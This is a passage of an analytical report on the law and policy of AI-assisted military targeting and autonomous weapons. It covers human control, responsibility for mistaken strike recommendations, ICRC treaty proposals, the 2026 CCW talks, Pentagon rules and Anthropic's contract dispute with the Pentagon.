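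Both adjectives are vague. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of faith groups calls the American wording "ill-defined" and objects that the defense secretary can change it without Congress. The vagueness has a purpose, since the appropriate level for intercepting a missile differs from the level for a planned strike. The directive also requires autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements apply to weapons, so software that compiles target lists can fall outside them. An analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that a House bill to extend the directive to mission planning would be a "big change".

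Meaningful human control has supporters within the US military. DiNapoli (2026), a major, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Defense Department should apply it to AI. Wood (2026) accepts the principle but calls some versions of it a ban in disguise. If a person must control every attack, no weapon may select and engage targets alone, which rules out missile defences that few people object to. A strict reading would also rule out older weapons that scatter several warheads, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions where each one lands.

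Wood proposes instead that people control a weapon through limits they set beforehand. For example, an anti-tank weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or release it only at night when farmers are at home, and program it to switch off after an hour. Within those limits the weapon acts alone, but it carries out its users' decisions. Wood compares it to a thermostat, which adjusts the heating automatically but remains under its owner's control.

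This account of control works well for weapons that attack distinctive objects. It works less well when nobody knows a learned model's limits precisely, for example when the buyer of a drone detector doesn't know that its training data contained no rotors. It is also little help when a system rates people as fighters, because limiting the hours or area of its use doesn't separate militants from their neighbours.

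Wood's standard for control is also easy to meet. Wood argues that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but uses it negligently. By the same reasoning, an officer who approves strikes without reviewing them has control of the targeting system and is negligent. Critics would say the officer has lost control. The officer acted wrongly on either view, but Wood's focuses attention on who is at fault.

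### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Suppose a model mislabels a grain store as an ammunition depot and recommends striking it. An analyst accepts the label, a lawyer raises no objection, and a commander with the proper authority gives formally valid approval for the strike, which kills eight farm workers.

Blanchard and Bruun note that responsibility rests with people and states, not with the software, for decision support as for autonomous weapons. A valid approval shows that the commander had the authority to order the strike, but not that he or she took the required precautions. If the file contained a recent photograph of grain lorries and there was time to open it, the commander failed to verify the target. If the evidence looked sound and no further check was feasible, the commander may have acted lawfully, because the lawfulness of the decision depends on the information reasonably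 available at the time.

Other people may bear more of the blame. A developer may have known that the model confuses grain stores with depots and kept quiet. Senior officers may have known that their staff could properly review 500 targets a day and ordered 1,000. Their order would then have prevented a proper check, and it would be unfair to blame only the officer who had 86 seconds to review each target.

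Blanchard and Bruun call this the problem of "many hands", and it can weaken the checks as well as make it harder to say who is to blame. If four people each catch 80 percent of errors independently, only 0.16 percent get past all of them. If only the first person checks and the other three sign because a colleague already has, 20 percent get through, even though the file has the same four signatures.

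DeWees and colleagues place ethical responsibility on the decision-maker to whom the value trade-offs can be traced. Under that rule someone is always responsible, but in this case the error was in identifying the building, and the commander's values may have been reasonable. The commander would still have to answer for deciding to rely on the model, which is a different failing and needs different evidence.

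War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, so a merely careless approval is more likely to lead to discipline than a trial. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no court convicts an individual. But if everyone acted reasonably on bad information, there may have been no violation, and the farm workers' families may have no legal claim.

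To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know what the approver saw, how long the file was open, which warnings appeared, and who set the day's quota. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) urges lawmakers to question the Pentagon about its use of AI for targeting and its protections for civilians. A good question would be whether the Pentagon keeps these records. Without better records, the approver is likely to take the blame, because the approver's name is easy to find in any system, while an order to work faster may never have been written down.

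## What these arguments imply for rules on autonomous weapons

The law of armed conflict binds whoever orders an attack, whatever software they use. Governments disagree about whether weapons that select and engage targets by themselves need extra rules. They debate this mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The claims about reliability, opacity and human approval lead to four kinds of rule, and a government can favour more than one.

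### Banning weapons whose effects nobody can foresee

People who think that opacity disqualifies a model from controlling a weapon tend to want a ban on unpredictable weapons. An attacker must limit an attack's effects to lawful targets, which is impossible if nobody can foresee what the weapon will do. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged governments to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and a companion rule that the weapons' functioning must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. UN Secretary-General António Guterres joined the Red Cross in calling for a treaty that bans unpredictable weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

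But an opaque weapon can still be predictable, just as a handler can predict a dog without understanding its mind. The Patriot followed readable rules, yet it still surprised the crews who shot down friendly aircraft. Opacity supports the ban only when it keeps people from predicting what a weapon will do, as when a drone detector encounters a type of drone missing from its training data.

It is also unclear how much foresight the ban would require. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 engagements. A force that plans 5,000 engagements can expect about five mistakes but cannot predict which engagements will produce them. If that estimate counts as anticipating the weapon's effects, good test results would satisfy the ban, which would then add little to existing law. If users must foresee the result of each engagement, the ban would also cover ordinary artillery,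 since no gunner knows exactly where each shell will land. The ban would matter most for weapons whose error rate can only be guessed, because the conditions of use differ from those in the tests or because the system keeps learning after its last test.

### Limiting targets and settings

The case for automatic fire in close defence depends on recognisable objects and small, clear areas. Governments could turn those conditions into a rule, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded scheme does. The ICRC proposes two such provisions. One would ban any autonomous weapon that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

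"By nature" excludes objects that are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian service. Suppose a weapon spends six hours searching for buses that an army has been using, and each hour a tenth of those still in military service go back to civilian use. By the end, 47 percent of the buses are civilian, whereas a tank's status would not have changed. Better image recognition wouldn't help, because the buses look the same as before.

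The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people wouldn't pose a significant risk of violations. It is concerned about civilians and about fighters who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons if states develop them, and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

A government at war could reply that these limits favour an enemy who fights without military vehicles. Rocket teams that drive ordinary pickup trucks would be safe from autonomous weapons, while an army with purpose-built launchers would not, which gives everyone a reason to mount rockets on civilian trucks. Jamming makes the problem worse, because if the enemy cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the only drone that can still stop an infantry assault may be one that picks out people by itself. The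 ICRC's rule would still let the army attack those trucks and soldiers if a person chose each target, so the military disadvantage depends on how often jamming prevents that. It could be large on a front like Ukraine's and close to zero against an enemy with no jammers.

### Relying on existing law and weapons review

If testing can show that a weapon is reliable enough, states may not need a new treaty. Russia takes this position in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for more restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for more expert work on how existing law applies and for states to share their practices voluntarily. Among scholars,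 Wood comes close to this view, arguing that commanders can control a weapon through limits they set before releasing it.

There is a good case against a broad ban on autonomous weapons. An attack on civilians is unlawful whether a soldier or a machine picks the target, and a broad ban might remove weapons that make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Singapore's delegate also said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out of it.

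Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, each state reviews the legality of its own weapons. No outside body checks the result, and the law sets no minimum level of reliability.

Software updates make such a review harder to rely on. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless trials. If the supplier updates the model every month and each version has to be tested this way, one weapon needs about 36,000 trials a year for one set of conditions. An army would be tempted to assume that each update changed little. The American delegate said that when and how to review modified systems was one of the questions that needed more time, and France said that the experts' text lacked provisions on it. Even a government that prefers existing law therefore accepts that how the law applies to changing software needs work.

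### Extending the rules to decision support

If an officer can approve strikes without really deciding anything, a treaty that covers only weapons that fire without approval will leave out much of the problem. Dorsey and Bo's criticism of targeting software points towards wider rules, as do Mysyshyn's testimony about the approval button and the House bill to extend the Pentagon's directive to mission planning.

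The Geneva talks cover decision support only marginally, if at all. In September the expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technical components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect and without intervention by a human operator. Software that only proposes names to an officer seems to fall outside this description.

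Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that the adopted wording may still reach further than governments intended. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. That excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any sensor may pass a target to any weapon, a data system could count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute, and states might then have to review it under Article 36. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

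The word "capable" also affects how weapons with several modes are classified. In a United Nations transcript of the group's final day, the chair explained that a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to qualify even when its crew has switched off the automatic mode. Blanchard and Bruun would classify the same battery by how its crew uses it.

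Opponents of wider rules can fairly object that "decision support" includes maps, spreadsheets and fuel forecasts, and that states which resist rules on weapons are unlikely to accept rules on the software their military staffs use. A rule about the quality of approval is also hard to write, because an officer can meet a minimum review time without reviewing anything.

An army could test the officers who review target nominations by planting known errors among the real ones, as instructors can in training, and counting how many each officer rejects. A block would prevent anyone from attacking the planted entries. With 20 planted errors, an officer who catches 80 percent would reject about 16, while one who rejects 2 percent of all nominations at random would probably reject none. Governments could adopt this test in their own regulations long before they agreed on a treaty.

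The four kinds of rule would treat the same systems very differently:

| System | Ban on unpredictable weapons | Limits on targets and settings | Existing law and review | Rules covering decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles | Allowed | Allowed in clear waters | Allowed if the state's review approves | No change |
| Learned drone interceptor over a city | Depends on tests against unfamiliar drones | Target allowed, setting doubtful | Allowed if the state's review approves | No change |
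| Loitering drone that picks out fighters | Probably banned | Banned | Allowed if the state's review approves | No change |
| Software that rates people for an officer to approve | Not covered | Not covered | Binds the officer, while the software may escape review | Covered |

Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, belongs in the bottom row. A treaty could therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people and still not cover that use of software.

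### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

The expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report describes autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. According to the chair, the measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

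The group reached consensus partly by removing language from the text. Brazil's delegate said in the United Nations transcript that all earlier versions had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, and that the final text did not. Cuba's delegate said explainability had also been dropped. These cuts weaken the case for either relying on existing law or adopting a ban, because both depend on states showing how their weapons behave. By July, the text no longer included the ICRC's limit of targets to military objectives by nature. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

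Control over a weapon's instructions was also disputed. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep a provision that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. France later listed limits on systems that modify their own mission parameters as one of the elements missing from the text. Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations despite these gaps.

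At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, and states including the United States and Russia blocked the proposal.

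On 21 November the conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will draft the instrument before deciding whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

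The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, under which the group could only formulate elements of a possible instrument. The main obstacle remains, because any single member can still block the outcome in 2028.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it, which supports Singapore's warning. But most states gave up the weapon, so a treaty without the great powers can still achieve something. At the September meeting, South Africa, India and South Korea warned against splitting the work between forums, although South Africa wanted binding negotiations to start.

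The UN General Assembly has kept up pressure without creating obligations. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons that called for completing the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A 2024 resolution sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea covers military AI more broadly. It affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but like most General Assembly resolutions it isn't binding.

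### The Political Declaration and the Pentagon's rules

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Under the declaration, states should conduct legal reviews, test systems for well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and train users to avoid automation bias. They should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

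The declaration covers military AI in general, so unlike the Geneva text, it applies to decision support. This breadth comes with weak commitments. The declaration bans nothing, and a state that breaks it faces no legal consequence.

American forces have more specific obligations under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version doesn't ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people. It requires testing, legal review and appropriate human judgement, and a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions. The deputy secretary can waive review by senior officials if the military need is urgent.

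The directive relies mostly on tests and review. Its exemption for local defence against equipment is based partly on the argument for limiting targets and settings. But the Pentagon uses those limits to decide which weapons need less scrutiny, whereas the ICRC would use them to decide which weapons states may have. The update the president ordered in June 2026 could change that.

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Under such a contract, the supplier can't impose limits of its own, which leaves only the law and the Pentagon's rules.

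### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using in Maven, would not accept those terms without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He did not object to such weapons in principle, writing that they might prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

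Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell answered that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

If the Pentagon didn't want fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's exception would have restricted it little at the time. But its plans could change, and under its own directive "all lawful purposes" can include these weapons once they pass review. The two sides therefore disagreed about who should decide when a model is reliable enough. An army can reasonably object if a supplier can switch off a capability in the middle of a war. But a supplier may know more than the buyer about how its model fails, and neither the law nor the directive sets an error rate that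 the buyer has to meet.

After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned the government's treatment of a contractor and did not address the reliability of language models as weapons.

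### Objections that better models would answer, and objections they would not

Amodei's argument would stop applying if autonomous weapons became reliable enough. Suppose soldiers misidentify five people in every 100 and a weapon misidentifies one, in tests that match real combat and include an enemy trying to fool it. Anyone who objected to the weapon only because it was unreliable would then have to accept it, and perhaps prefer it. Models have improved since February 2026, so a company or government that objects on these grounds ought to say what test results would change its position.

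Other objections would apply even to a perfect model. Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". He and the president of the Red Cross described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a "moral red line" in a joint statement quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. A Red Cross expert quoted by JURIST objects that such weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations. On this view, a person whom a machine selects for death is wronged even if the killing was lawful and a soldier would have made the same choice.

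Artillery is a difficult case for the principled objection, because a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it either, and few people think that this makes artillery immoral in itself. A defender of the objection could reply that a shell doesn't sort people, whereas an autonomous weapon compares each person with a profile and kills those who match. But the commander who released the weapon did decide that force was justified in that place, as the artillery commander did. Accuracy tests can't settle the remaining dispute, which is whether a human decision about a group is enough or whether someone has to decide about each person the weapon singles out.

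Better models might weaken one reason for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because they could learn to recognise surrender. They would probably strengthen another, the fear that police forces and armed groups will acquire such weapons, because a reliable weapon is more useful to a government that wants to shoot protesters. Shereshevsky's argument about scale also becomes more pressing as software improves, since it rests on the assumption that every target is correct.

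These differences affect how governments should write the rules. If they restrict a weapon only because it is unreliable, they can set a standard of evidence and lift the restriction for a particular use once the weapon meets it. The expert group could draft such a standard in 2027, beginning with the requirements for reliability and predictability that it dropped. If governments object on principle to machines selecting people as targets and ban it for that reason, they would have no reason to include a clause that reopens the question whenever accuracy improves.
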